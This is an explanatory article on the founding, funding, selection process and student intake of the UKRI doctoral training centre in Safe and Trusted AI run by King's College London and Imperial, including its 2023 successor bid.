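# The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI: how it was founded and funded

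## What the centre is, and why the government paid for AI doctorates

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (artificial intelligence), or STAI, is a PhD programme in London that lasts four years. King's College London leads it in partnership with Imperial College London. Its public funding comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which has brought together the UK's seven research councils since 2018. UKRI announced STAI on 21 February 2019 as one of 16 new centres for doctorates in artificial intelligence. King's expected to admit around 65 students over five yearly intakes, starting that September, according to its news item of the same day, *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019).

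Students belong to King's or Imperial, depending on their main supervisor, and can use the resources of both, according to STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts*. Each student has their own research project. STAI CDT's *PhD programme* also describes a shared programme that includes technical courses, training in the philosophy and ethics of AI, a group project and a hackathon with industrial partners, internships and a yearly retreat. Michael Luck, a computer scientist at King's, was the founding director, with Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial as deputy. Elizabeth Black of King's and Alessandra Russo of Imperial took over from them in 2023 (STAI CDT, 2023).

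King's gave the words in the centre's name fairly modest meanings. An AI system is safe if someone can give some assurance about how it will behave, and trusted if people can have confidence in its decisions and the reasons for them. In a December leaflet, King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019), the university specified that "the average user" should be able to have this confidence. It was worried that nobody could offer enough assurance about how AI systems would behave in fields such as autonomous vehicles and image recognition. Neither definition specifies how much assurance is enough, and under the 2019 wording a system could be trusted without deserving it. The centre has since corrected the second problem by using "trustworthy" and asking for "well-placed confidence" on the STAI CDT home page.

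King's proposed using model-based AI, which the centre now calls symbolic AI. A model here is an explicit description of a system, written in logic or another formal language, that both people and programs can read. In machine learning, by contrast, a program picks up patterns from large amounts of data, and nobody writes the rules down. Researchers can verify an explicit model by checking, through proof or exhaustive search, that the behaviour it describes never breaks a given requirement. Planning software, one of the research areas King's listed, works out a sequence of actions from such a model, so that the plan is "correct by construction". Since every step follows from the model, the software can also show a user why it chose that step. These guarantees apply to a real machine only as far as the model accurately describes the machine and its surroundings.

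### Three ways to fund a PhD

A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is a grant-funded programme that trains PhD students on one theme, in cohorts that start each academic year, with shared courses alongside each student's own research. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that ran the 2018 competition for AI centres, also funds doctorates through Doctoral Training Partnerships, which are block grants to universities, and Industrial CASE awards, which go to projects that companies choose. EPSRC's *CDT 2018 Call* (2018), a set of slides for applicants, compares the three routes.

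| | Centre for Doctoral Training | Doctoral Training Partnership | Industrial CASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of subject | A theme, which can answer a priority that EPSRC has named | The university decides, within EPSRC's remit | The company decides, one PhD at a time |
| How EPSRC shares out the money | By competition | By a formula tied to the university's grant income | By a formula tied to companies' recorded investment in EPSRC grants |
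| Length of a studentship | Four years | Three to four years | Four years |
| Cohorts | Always | At the university's choice | Not as a rule |
| Share of EPSRC's doctoral training | About 45% | About 45% | About 10% |

Block grants and CASE awards give a minister little control over how many doctorates are funded in a particular subject. Extra block-grant money would have gone to the universities with the largest grant income, which could have spent it on other subjects. Extra CASE money would have followed the interests of companies that already worked with EPSRC. A CDT competition lets the funder name the subject and choose among the bids. The process is slower and more demanding, because EPSRC wanted each applicant to show a need for training in cohorts and would not accept a larger number of students as a sufficient reason.

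### From the Hall–Pesenti review to the competition

The wish for more AI doctorates goes back to a review of the British AI industry that ministers announced in March 2017 as part of their Digital Strategy. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of BenevolentTech, led the review. Their proposals came out on 15 October 2017 under the title *Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK* (UK government, 2017).

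The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists 18 proposals, and the one on doctorates is among those on the supply of skills. Hall and Pesenti asked government and universities to create at least "an additional 200 PhD places dedicated to AI", and wanted the number to grow every year as the country trained and attracted more academics. They gave no cost in the recommendation and did not ask for CDTs. None of the 18 proposals is about the safety of AI systems. The closest is a proposal for the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to develop a framework for explaining decisions made by AI. The case for the money was economic, and safety came in later as the theme of individual centres such as STAI.

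Ministers took up the proposal within weeks. In the Industrial Strategy White Paper of November 2017, the UK government made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" and promised £45 million for additional PhDs in AI and related disciplines, with a target of at least 200 extra places *a year* by 2020–21. Hall and Pesenti had not written "a year" in their recommendation, so their 200 places could mean a single batch of students, whereas 200 a year for five years makes 1,000. In the Autumn Budget of 2017, the government set aside over £75 million for the review's main recommendations and would "initially" fund 450 PhD researchers, according to a summary by the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE, 2017).

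The larger sum of £100 million appeared in the AI Sector Deal, an agreement between government and industry dated 26 April 2018 (UK government, 2018). Ministers launched it at Imperial (Johns, *UK launches £1bn AI fund at Imperial College London*). The £100 million was for studentships through EPSRC's CDT competition, and industry was to add an estimated £60 million (UK government, *AI Sector Deal*). One passage of the same document still includes the earlier figure of 450 places, next to the newer promises. If the £45 million and the 450 researchers of autumn 2017 belong together, they come to £100,000 of public money per student, the same rate as £100 million for 1,000 students. On that reading, ministers more than doubled the scheme in about five months.

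The Sector Deal noted that PhD enrolments in AI had almost doubled between 2013 and 2015, to just under 400. An extra 200 each year was an increase of about half. As evidence of a shortage, the document cites a consultation with AI academics, which found that one institution was turning away 13 viable candidates for every master's place. This is weak support for spending on doctorates in particular, because it covers a single institution and a different degree.

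UKRI invited bids for AI centres before the Sector Deal was published. EPSRC had opened a competition for CDTs across its own subjects on 17 January 2018, and on 5 February news came that UKRI would also invest in AI centres and had asked EPSRC to deliver them through the same competition. UK Solar Physics, a website for researchers in that field, reprinted the AI call as *UKRI Centres for Doctoral Training to develop UK's skills in Artificial Intelligence*. The text cites both the Hall–Pesenti review and the White Paper as its background. EPSRC handled the process for all seven research councils, so bids could come from medicine or the humanities as well as computer science. The funding was "subject to budget confirmation". Universities had to submit their first, short bids by 28 March, four weeks before the Sector Deal came out with its £100 million.

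### How many students: 950 or 1,000

In its slides of March 2018 EPSRC gave the planned number of students who would start each year. There were to be 150 in the academic year 2019/20 and then 200 a year for four years:

$$150 + 4 \times 200 = 950$$

Press releases gave this number as 1,000. Rounding is the simplest explanation, but the first intake may also have grown. In the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2019), a progress paper of May 2019, ministers expected "the first 200 AI PhDs" to begin, and five intakes of that size would make exactly 1,000. The difference is small for a single centre. An equal share among 16 centres would be about 59 students using the lower total and 62 or 63 using 1,000. King's expected about 65, slightly more than either.

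The 1,000 in the Sector Deal is a different figure. Ministers promised that by 2025 there would be at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places "at any one time", which means students enrolled at the same time. If 200 students start each year and each stays for four years, no more than 800 are enrolled at once, and the number falls as soon as new intakes stop. The centres of 2019 therefore could not have met this target alone, though AI doctorates that the government supported by other routes would presumably count towards it too.

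### The announcement of February 2019 and its repetitions

On 21 February 2019 UKRI named the 16 centres it had selected at 14 universities, with two each at Edinburgh and University College London. Imperial, a partner in STAI, also had its own centre for AI in healthcare. The same day, Times Higher Education reported total funding of £201 million, with £100 million from UKRI, £78 million from industrial partners and £23 million from the universities. The partners' share was well above the £60 million that the Sector Deal had foreseen. However, partners could contribute in kind, for example through staff time or access to data, so the £201 million was not all cash. These figures cover the whole round and don't show what STAI received.

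Times Higher Education wrongly dated Hall's review to April 2018 and credited it with a proposal for 200 extra studentships a year. Both the month and the wording of the proposal come from the Sector Deal.

A government release of the same month, carried by FE News, gave a different total of "up to £110 million" in government investment. This covered a wider package that also included master's places and research fellowships. The first Turing AI Fellowships, for established researchers, cost £8.5 million by the government's later figures, which accounts for most of the difference.

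Eight months later, ministers presented the centres again. The UK government's press release of 24 October 2019, *Government backs next generation of scientists to transform healthcare*, announced £370 million for 2,700 new PhD places. The biosciences accounted for £170 million and 1,700 places, and the AI centres for the other £200 million and 1,000 places. The notes for editors list the same 16 centres as in February and break the AI funding down into the same £100 million, £78 million and £23 million. The release included no new money for STAI, and the month in which King's expected its first students had already passed.

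Some of the press reported the October release as new. *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan* (Morgan, 2019) notes that the government had announced the funding in 2018, but presents the host universities as newly confirmed, although the same magazine had printed the full list in February. The headline also gives the number of centres as 14, when there were 14 universities and 16 centres.

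UKRI describes a "£100 million investment in 2018", the year of the competition and the Sector Deal. The date also distinguishes this round from the further £117 million that UKRI put into AI centres from 2023. In the STAI CDT notice about the change of directors, the centre's staff also date its "inception" to 2018. The decision to spend the money therefore dates from 2018, and the public announcement of the awards and the first students from 2019.

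Sources differ in the same way on the length of the programme. The UK government wrote in October 2019 that the centres would train 1,000 PhD students "over the next 5 years", while UKRI says around 1,000 over eight years. The five years cover the intakes, from 2019 to 2023. The eight years run from 2019 to 2027, when students who entered in autumn 2023 would complete a four-year course. The government's statement could not be literally true, because by October 2024 only the first two intakes, some 350 to 400 students across all 16 centres, could have finished four years.

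## How King's and Imperial won the award

King's and Imperial had to pass two rounds of selection in 2018. The first required a short outline, and the second a full proposal, with peer review and an interview. The AI competition followed the same steps as EPSRC's general competition for engineering and the physical sciences, but the two had separate interview panels and funding decisions.

### The outline, February to May

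Universities had just over seven weeks, from 5 February to 28 March, to write an outline. UKRI was looking for around 15 centres, according to the call reprinted by UK Solar Physics. By March the plan was for 10 to 20, according to EPSRC's *CDT 2018 Call External Engagement* (2018).

EPSRC limited the number of outlines a university could submit as the lead, based on the university's research income from EPSRC and its staff numbers in engineering and the physical sciences. AI bids generally had to meet the conditions of the main competition, so STAI probably counted towards King's limit but not Imperial's. Imperial led a separate bid for its healthcare centre.

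The outline panels met in the week of 14 May. They looked for a national need for training in cohorts, a convincing vision and leadership, and a good research environment. In the general competition, applicants had about four pages to make this case. According to EPSRC's *Centres for Doctoral Training Town Meeting* (2018), the slides from a briefing on 13 June, the panels were "rigorous" and kept to the written criteria and the evidence in each application. Very few applicants received individual feedback. EPSRC invited 37 AI bids to the next stage but did not say how many outlines it had received.

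### The full proposal, due on 31 July

At the June briefing, EPSRC told applicants that everything it said applied to both competitions unless stated otherwise. AI applicants also had their own call document, but the detailed rules available today come from the equivalent document for the general competition, by EPSRC (2018). King's and Imperial probably worked under much the same rules.

Before sending proposals to reviewers, staff rejected any that did not meet a list of minimum conditions. An AI centre had to be at least 50% relevant to AI, support at least 50 students, and cover part of its cost from outside UKRI. In the general competition, applicants also could not exceed the sum in their outline by more than 10% or substantively change the centre it described. If the same rules applied to AI centres, King's and Imperial had largely settled STAI's design and budget by the end of March.

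Every centre also had to train its students in responsible innovation, which means considering the social, economic and environmental effects of research while planning and doing it. EPSRC told applicants that this was "not just about ethics" and could affect which projects a centre chose. Proposals without such training were ineligible, so STAI's courses on the ethical and legal implications of AI were partly a condition of entry. The other 36 bidders had to offer something similar.

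The main document was a case for support of up to 15 pages. Applicants added two pages each on the centre's likely impact, on equality and diversity, and on the resources they wanted, plus a one-page table of costs. Together these came to up to 22 pages, not counting the application form and the letters. EPSRC did not allow CVs. Some applicants had put information for reviewers in the cover letter, which reviewers never saw.

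Each partner had to write a letter promising a specific contribution, such as money, equipment, teaching or help with supervision. EPSRC refused letters of general support, and a seat on the advisory board did not count as a contribution. The partner also had to explain in the letter what it and the students would gain. In the general competition, the letter had to have a recent date and be signed by someone senior enough to commit the organisation.

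Universities bidding together had to submit a single application, normally naming no more than ten people as the core management team. STAI's team was within this limit when the centre opened for PhD applications. Black (2019), in *up to 15 PhD studentships in AI available at King’s College London*, listed seven directors, four from King's and three from Imperial.

### Peer review and the interview

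EPSRC sent the proposals to outside experts. Applicants nominated five reviewers, at least three of them from abroad, and the research councils with an interest in a proposal suggested others. The applicants then saw the anonymous comments and could reply by mid-October.

Interviews took place in the week of 5 November. Four panels handled the 37 AI bids, about nine each, according to an EPSRC newsletter (2019). Each bidding team could send at most three people, who could include a student or an industrial partner. The panels had four or five members, some of them specialists in doctoral training with no background in the bid's subject. They asked all candidates broadly the same questions, only a few of which were technical.

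Under the guidance for panels in the general competition, which UKRI released with its *Freedom of Information request* (2019), the panel talked privately for 10 minutes, questioned the team for 45, and then had 15 minutes to agree on an assessment. Candidates could not give a presentation. The panel's recommendation depended mainly on the interview, so a strong written proposal could still fail if the team's three representatives answered badly.

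Reviewers and panels in both competitions used the same six criteria. The maximum scores below come from the guidance for the general panels.

| Criterion | Maximum score | What a bidder had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the training | 20 | A well-designed programme that gains from teaching students in cohorts, with good supervisors and facilities |
| National importance | 20 | A need for these skills in the UK, and employers who could take on the graduates |
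| Partnerships and engagement | 10 | Partners who would improve the training, and a plan for keeping and developing the relationships |
| Equality, diversity and inclusion | 10 | A strategy for the centre's own field, with measures of progress |
| Management and governance | 10 | A team able to run a large grant, and independent advice |
| Value for money | 10 | Justified costs, and good use of contributions from partners |

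Panel members chose a verbal description for each criterion, from "inappropriate" to "fully meets the criterion", and EPSRC converted these into scores. The first two criteria were worth 40 of the 80 points. Partners and value for money together were worth 20, so a centre with modest industrial support could still do well if its training was good and the country needed it.

EPSRC also tried to stop panels from judging a partner's interest by the amount of cash it offered. Any non-academic partner named in ten or more bids across the two competitions had to sort those bids into up to three levels of priority. UKRI staff told the panel a bid's level only after the panel had discussed its assessment. Applicants never learned which level their partners had given their bids.

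### The decision and the odds

UKRI based its final decision on the panels' assessments and on how well the winners as a group would cover different disciplines and priorities, so a good bid could lose to one that filled a gap. In the general competition, panels sorted their bids into four bands by quality, and EPSRC could choose a bid from a lower band if it was good enough.

The decisions could be close. For example, panel G, a general panel, interviewed 11 teams. UKRI funded both bids in the top band but only one of the five in the second band, which was defined as "very good proposals".

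EPSRC gave the final numbers for both competitions:

| | Full proposals | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI centres | 37 | 16 | 43% |
| General competition | 198 | 75 | 38% |

The AI bids did slightly better: 16 of the 37 won, compared with the 14 that would have won at the general rate. The budget also strongly affected the odds, because the plan to fund 10 to 20 centres from 37 bids meant a success rate between 27% and 54%. The AI and general rates both leave out bids that failed at the outline stage, so a university starting in February 2018 had a lower chance of winning.

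EPSRC had planned to decide in December 2018, but UKRI did not announce the winners until 21 February 2019, which left little time to recruit students for September. By 7 March, Elizabeth Black was advertising places at STAI on a mailing list for AI researchers. The first application deadline was 17 March, and Black expected further rounds.

### What is public about the bid

Neither King's nor UKRI appears to have published STAI's proposal, its reviews or its scores. In the general competition, EPSRC promised to keep winning applications confidential except for the summary, institution, partners and named investigators, which go into public databases such as UKRI's Gateway to Research.

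In 2019, UKRI partly refused a Freedom of Information request for the scores and rankings of panel G, which did not assess STAI's bid. The panel's three winners were Leeds, with a centre in fluid dynamics; Warwick, with one in modelling materials and other complex systems; and Cambridge, with one in propulsion and power. All three belonged to the general competition, and no panel handled bids from both that competition and STAI's. UKRI withheld the reviewers' scores as personal data, and the interview questions because they might help future applicants. It released the bands but did not say which unsuccessful university was in which.

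### The case for safe and trusted AI

Much of the argument in King's and Imperial's bid can be pieced together from what they published after winning. They wrote that material for the press and prospective students, so the bid may have had a different emphasis.

King's and Imperial started from problems with existing AI. Besides the lack of assurance about safety, King's College London said in a leaflet of December 2019 that AI systems often did not explain their decisions, did not always follow social norms and could be distorted by biased data. It also said that their own engineers sometimes could not understand them. King's saw these as problems even when a system was usually correct.

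The proposed answer was to work with explicit models, which researchers can verify and users can follow. In its announcement, King's College London divided the work into six research areas:

- **Verification and testing** provides guarantees about how a system will behave.
- **Logic in AI** provides languages for representing knowledge and drawing conclusions from it.
- **Planning** produces plans of action that are correct by construction.
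- **Argumentation and dialogue** sets out the reasons for and against a decision, so that people and AI systems can reach one together.
- **Norms and provenance** covers rules for behaviour within an organisation, and records of where data came from, which help to trace anomalies.
- **Human-oriented AI** deals with communication and collaboration between people and machines.

Verification and planning mostly serve safety, while argumentation and human-oriented AI mostly serve trust. Research on norms directly addresses the complaint about social conventions. The areas fit the problem well, but they also follow the strengths of the two departments, which King's described as renowned for model-based AI. Those strengths would have helped with the first criterion, the quality and capacity of the research team and its supervisors.

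Neither the leaflet nor the announcement explains how researchers would build an explicit model of software that learns from data, although the unsafe systems that King's had in mind, such as autonomous vehicles, rely heavily on such software. Reviewers could reasonably have asked about this gap in the argument, and the bid may have addressed it.

The clearest statement on national importance is in IIIA-CSIC's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, the abstract of a talk by Natalia Criado, a founding co-director. Criado presented the centre's students as "the first generation" of specialists in making AI safe and trustworthy. If no such group existed yet, the country needed a programme to produce one, and shared training made more sense than a few extra PhD places in existing departments. The abstract gives no figures for employer demand for these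 specialists.

King's described a "diverse range" of industrial partners, including startups and large corporations, and Black also mentioned the public sector, but neither named any partners. STAI CDT's *Partnerships* doesn't name any either, but explains that many sponsor a research project and work with its supervisors, while others support the training. STAI CDT's *People* lists members of the independent advisory board from the UK's business department, the US Naval Research Laboratory and several universities, though they may not all have been part of the original plan.

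Michael Luck brought seniority and a research record to the bid. When UKRI announced the award, he was executive dean of the Faculty of Natural and Mathematical Sciences at King's. The faculty includes the Department of Informatics, where the centre was based. A dean can commit staff and space that an ordinary professor can't, and reviewers had to assess whether the team could manage a large grant. Alessio Lomuscio led the Imperial side. Imperial College London used the example of self-driving cars and how they might reason about the people they meet on the road.

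### Bath's different answer to a similar problem

The University of Bath won a centre with a similar title in the same round, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI). It was to train at least 60 students, compared with about 65 at STAI. Bath, like King's and Imperial, thought that people needed better reasons to rely on AI, but it disagreed with them about whom to train.

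The University of Bath (2019) wanted to recruit engineers, social scientists and policy experts as well as AI specialists, and have them work in mixed teams. It called the result "specialists with perspectives". Some would build AI systems, and others would advise on regulation or decide whether an organisation should use AI. King's, by contrast, wanted to train scientists and engineers in one family of techniques. Its students would also learn about law and society, but mainly as people who develop the technology.

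Bath's research was broad. ART-AI's *UKRI CDT in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI* lists subjects from algorithms to ethics and public policy, and includes both machine learning and symbolic AI. King's could offer more depth in symbolic AI and explain more clearly how its methods might make a system safer, but Bath was better placed to study questions that can't be settled by proof, such as who should be held responsible for a harmful decision.

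Bath was also more open about its partners. It announced more than 30 and named several, including Rolls-Royce, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Church of England. The letters from King's partners are confidential, so Bath's openness does not mean that it had more support.

UKRI has not explained why it chose both centres. They overlapped in subject but little in method or in the students they wanted to recruit, so a funder looking for broad coverage had little reason to treat them as duplicates.

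## What the grant paid for, and the students it supported

King's and Imperial won a training grant. EPSRC set out the main terms at its June 2018 briefing, but STAI's own accounts are not public. As with the bid, some details come only from EPSRC's rules for the general competition.

### Forty studentships, and outside money for the rest

A centre had to support at least 50 students over five cohorts, with ten or more expected in each. UKRI would pay studentship costs for the equivalent of at most 40 students. These costs are a student's stipend (a tax-free living allowance), tuition fee, and research expenses such as conference travel. Universities or partners outside UKRI had to pay at least 20% of the whole centre's studentship costs, a contribution EPSRC called "leverage".

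For a centre of exactly 50 students, the cap of 40 and the 20% rule come to the same thing, because others have to pay for ten students out of 50. In a larger centre the cap is the stricter of the two. King's planned about 65 students, so the outside share at STAI had to be at least:

$$\frac{65 - 40}{65} = \frac{25}{65} \approx 38\%$$

The 20% rule alone would have required outside money for only 13 students. The figure of 25 follows from the general rules and King's estimate of student numbers, not from an account published by STAI. It is a minimum, because King's and Imperial may have asked UKRI for fewer than 40 studentships.

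The same cap of 40 studentships per centre meant that grants to the sixteen centres could fund at most 640 of the 1,000 new PhD students the government had promised, so others had to pay for at least a third of the places.

EPSRC also set minimum rates for the general competition. Over four years a student cost at least £59,108 in stipend and £17,040 in fees, or £76,148 altogether. At these rates, 40 students cost about £3.0 million and 25 cost about £1.9 million. These figures exclude research expenses, for which EPSRC set no standard amount. The rates are for 2018/19, and UKRI later adjusted successful bids for expected inflation.

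STAI did not have to divide its students into 40 paid for by UKRI and 25 paid for by others. In the general competition, a centre could share a student's costs between funders as long as UKRI's part was at least half. A centre could therefore have given all 65 students some UKRI money, for example by paying 15 in full and 50 by half:

$$15 + \frac{50}{2} = 40$$

The universities had to underwrite the minimum leverage, paying it themselves if a partner did not, because EPSRC wanted every centre to reach 50 students. Universities did not have to guarantee further money promised by another funder. King's and Imperial therefore had to guarantee about ten studentships, while the other 15 could depend on partners. If those partners had withdrawn, STAI could have shrunk to 50 students and still met its terms.

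Companies have promised some of the outside money. The home page of the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI lists "£1m+" as "Industry funding committed", which is separate from UKRI's award. The centre does not say how much of this is cash or how much is for studentships, though it lists student sponsorship among the ways companies can take part. If all of it went to studentships, £1 million would pay for 13 students at the minimum rates, about half of the 25. The universities or other partners would have had to fund the rest.

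### Running costs

UKRI also paid to run each centre. Under the general rules, a new centre could ask for set-up costs in its first year, salaries for core staff such as a director or manager, and the cost of training the cohort together. It could not ask for the cost of supervising students' research, or for equipment worth £10,000 or more.

Supervision was the larger of the costs that the grant excluded, because EPSRC thought a centre of this size needed 20 to 40 supervisors. The universities had to pay for the supervisors' time, and for buildings and other overheads. The limit on equipment probably mattered less at STAI than it would have at a centre for laboratory science, since much of STAI's research is in logic and software.

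EPSRC classified the costs of individual and shared training differently. A summer school counted as a research expense if one student attended for a research project, but as a running cost if the whole cohort attended to learn a general technique. This affected how much a centre had to raise, because the 20% rule applied only to studentship costs.

Before work began, universities that shared a centre in the general competition also had to sign an agreement on how to divide its resources. King's and Imperial do not appear to have published theirs.

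### Why the grant lasted 102 months

Each grant had to last exactly 102 months, or eight and a half years. Five yearly intakes of students, each studying for four years, take up eight years, and EPSRC added six months for setting up and closing down.

A grant could start between 1 April and 1 October 2019. The table shows how the grant's start date affected students who began on 1 October.

| Start of grant | End of grant | Time before the first cohort | Time left after the fifth cohort's four years |
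|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2019 | 30 September 2027 | Six months | None |
| 1 October 2019 | 31 March 2028 | None | Six months |

STAI's last cohort started in the first week of October 2023, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2023). If the grant began in April 2019, it will end just as these students complete their fourth year. EPSRC warned applicants that an April start left "no wiggle room". An October start would give the last students more time, but King's and Imperial would have had to recruit the first cohort and prepare its courses before the grant began.

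Under the general rules, EPSRC would extend a grant for a part-time student who needed longer, but would pay only that student's costs during the extra time. It would not accept a centre's slow spending as a reason for an extension.

### Payments and checks

EPSRC planned to pay all centres on one standard timetable. Under its June 2018 draft, centres would receive set-up money in the first quarter of the grant and running costs in equal payments throughout. Studentship money would follow a bell curve because cohorts overlap, and EPSRC assumed that all five cohorts would be the same size. A centre that takes 13 new students a year has 13 students in its first year, 26 in the second, 39 in the third, and 52 in the fourth and fifth. The number then falls by 13 a year until the last students finish.

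Every centre had to report yearly on its application rates, its students' backgrounds, and equality and diversity. EPSRC also required financial reports from centres in this round because of the size of the grants, and it could step in before releasing a payment. Each centre also had a contact at UKRI, whom it had to invite to its advisory board at least once a year.

EPSRC expected to review each centre once, after the third cohort had started, which for STAI means autumn 2021 or later. The review could have serious consequences because EPSRC kept the right to change a centre's funding and to restrict payments for new cohorts. UKRI and the centre do not appear to have published the result of STAI's review. STAI admitted its two largest known cohorts in 2022 and 2023, so the review evidently did not stop recruitment.

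### How much STAI received

The value of STAI's award does not appear on the centre's website, in King's announcement, or in UKRI's *2018 CDT Exercise*, which lists all the centres funded in the round. UKRI refers readers to its Gateway to Research database for further information. The grant's value and exact dates are unconfirmed, but its reference number is probably EP/S023356/1.

The £3.0 million for 40 studentships leaves out research expenses, running costs and inflation, and is based on a lower stipend than STAI paid, so it is not an estimate of the award.

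### Recruiting the first cohort

King's had about seven months to fill its first places, and the first deadline, 17 March, came 24 days after the announcement. A research group at Imperial directed readers to the vacancies on 1 March in SAIL's *Safe & Trusted AI CDT* (2019). The University of Amsterdam's logic institute also carried a notice, ILLC's *Multiple PhD Position in Safe and Trusted AI*, which offered up to 15 places a year for five years. That would have made at most 75 students, ten more than King's had planned.

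At least 12 students started in 2019. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI has profiles of 11 of them, and SAIL's *Three new PhD students join the group!* (2019) names one more among three who joined the Imperial group through the centre. One of those three had already been a master's student in the group. Imperial therefore had at least three of the 2019 students, but the centre does not seem to have published the total or the split between the two universities.

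Twelve students was a respectable result for such a short campaign. It was above EPSRC's expected minimum of ten and close to the average of 13 a year that King's needed to reach 65.

The students came from several subjects, including pure mathematics, physics and sociology. Many of their projects dealt with software that learns from data, which King's had hardly discussed when it presented the centre. One student set out to verify neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern machine learning. Another wanted to explain a neural network's decisions by describing its behaviour in logical rules. A third studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and used verification to distinguish safe exploration from unsafe exploration. Two more studied how to make AI systems act in line with human values. These students applied symbolic methods to learned systems,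 so they did not have to replace them with explicit models.

### Who could get funding

In October 2019 the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2019) advertised places for the following year. Each came with four years of fees, an allowance for research and travel, and a stipend of around £17,000 a year. EPSRC's minimum stipend for 2018/19 was £14,777. A yearly increase may explain some of the difference, and the cost of living in London probably explains much of the rest.

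Home and EU students were eligible for funding. There was also one place for an international student, starting in September 2019. That month had already passed, so the date was either a mistake for 2020 or left over from an earlier advert.

A single international place fits the funder's rules. In the general competition, EPSRC let a university give up to 10% of its new studentships each year to students who did not meet UKRI's residence requirements, and 10% of 12 places is just over one. The university could average the 10% across all its EPSRC training grants, so King's could give one centre more of these places and another fewer. It could not charge these students the difference between the home fee and the higher international fee, so each of these places cost the university more.

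### The later cohorts

The same advert changed the offer from "up to 15" students a year to at least 12 a year for the next four years. With the first cohort, this would make at least 60 students.

The second cohort fell just short, with 11 students. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2020) welcomed them in October 2020 at an event held online because of the pandemic. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI has profiles of ten students from the third cohort, which entered in 2021, but the cohort may have been larger. Their projects include tests for machine learning systems, a check for bias in training data, and fairer ways to moderate and recommend content on online platforms.

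Recruitment for 2022 took much longer than the hurried campaign of 2019. On 9 November 2021, Meroño Peñuela (2021) emailed a mailing list to advertise 12 fully funded places, with a first deadline in December. The following May, Meroño Peñuela (2022) again advertised 12 places, with a final deadline of 15 June. In October the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2022) welcomed 14 students, two more than advertised, and met them in person after two years online.

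For 2023, Meroño Peñuela (2022) mentioned only "a number of" scholarships. The centre admitted 20 students, its largest cohort.

| Year of entry | Places advertised | Students who started |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Up to 15 | At least 12 |
| 2020 | At least 12 | 11 |
| 2021 | At least 12 | At least 10 |
| 2022 | 12 | 14 |
| 2023 | Number not given | 20 |
| Total | | At least 67 |

The total is slightly above the 65 that King's had planned. After four cohorts the centre had at least 47 students, up to 18 short of the plan, and UKRI did not fund a cohort in 2024. The directors may have made the last cohort so large to use places and money left over from earlier years, since EPSRC would not accept slow spending as a reason to extend a grant. More partners may also have sponsored students by then. The centre has not explained the increase.

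The grant may not have supported all 67 students. In *Apply Now*, the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI offers at least four studentships at King's for "aligned" students, who take part in the centre's activities but are not funded directly by it. Research council money from other schemes could fund aligned students, although it did not count as leverage. The centre's welcome notices do not specify whether they include aligned students. If they do, the centre itself may have awarded fewer than 65 studentships, even though more than 65 students joined its cohorts.

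## The bid for a successor, and what followed

The 2019 award covered five intakes of students, the last in October 2023. King's and Imperial could support existing students until the grant ended in 2027 or 2028, but they needed a new grant to admit another UKRI-funded cohort. UKRI ran a second competition for AI centres in 2023. The winners were to take their first students in 2024/25, so a successful bid would have continued STAI's yearly intakes without a gap.

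### The terms of the 2023 competition

UKRI offered up to £117 million for 10 to 15 centres. The competition again had an outline stage and a full stage. Each centre was to be about the same size as before, with five cohorts on a four-year doctorate, at least 50 students in all, and 20 to 40 supervisors.

UKRI again expected others to pay for some of the students. The University of Lincoln's outline for a centre in agriculture and food was one of 32 that reached the full stage. Lincoln planned to train 60 students, with UKRI paying for 40 and industry and the universities paying for the other 20 (UKRI, 2023). Forty was also the most students UKRI would pay for at any one centre in the 2018 round.

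| | 2018 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI funding | £100 million | £117 million |
| Bids invited to the full stage | 37 | 32 |
| Centres funded | 16 | 12 |
| Average per centre | £6.25 million | £9.75 million |
| First students | 2019/20 | 2024/25 |

The average award rose by more than half, partly because stipends were higher. UKRI's basic rate for 2024/25 was about £19,200, roughly 30% above the minimum for 2018/19. UKRI also offered to pay 100% of the "full economic cost", which in British research funding normally includes overheads and staff time. In 2018 the universities had to cover those themselves.

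The rules on subject matter were tighter than in 2018. A centre now had to focus on AI in at least one of seven priority areas. Six were fields of application, such as health, defence and the creative industries. The seventh, responsible and trustworthy AI, was the obvious place for a successor to STAI. UKRI wanted students in this area to learn about fairness, bias and ethics as well as the technology. Bids on the mathematical and computational foundations of AI, with no clear application, belonged in a separate EPSRC competition. King's and Imperial were strongest in logic and verification, which are close to those foundations, so they had good reason to stress the practical uses of their methods.

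A university could lead at most two outlines but could be a partner in any number. Imperial took part in at least three of the 32 that went through: its own bid in digital healthcare, the joint bid with King's, and one led by the University of Reading on the environment, energy and food.

Existing centres had no formal advantage. UKRI welcomed bids to "refresh" them, but judged these alongside bids for new centres, by the same criteria, and gave reviewers no information about existing centres. Applicants could still describe their own record. Swansea University, for example, wrote that its bid built on the AI centre it was already running. King's and Imperial did not mention STAI in their published summary.

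### What King's and Imperial proposed

The two universities called their bid the UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence, or STaR-AI (reference EP/Y009134/1). Elizabeth Black, who became director of STAI the same year, led a team of nine, six from King's and three from Imperial. The team included Alessandra Russo, who took over the Imperial side of STAI that year, but not the founding directors, Michael Luck and Alessio Lomuscio.

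The new title added the word "responsible", by which the team meant that developers should anticipate and control a system's possible effects, with help from people who see it from different perspectives. The team also broadened "trusted" to include confidence that an AI system's decisions "uphold societal values", which is harder to verify than whether software meets a technical specification.

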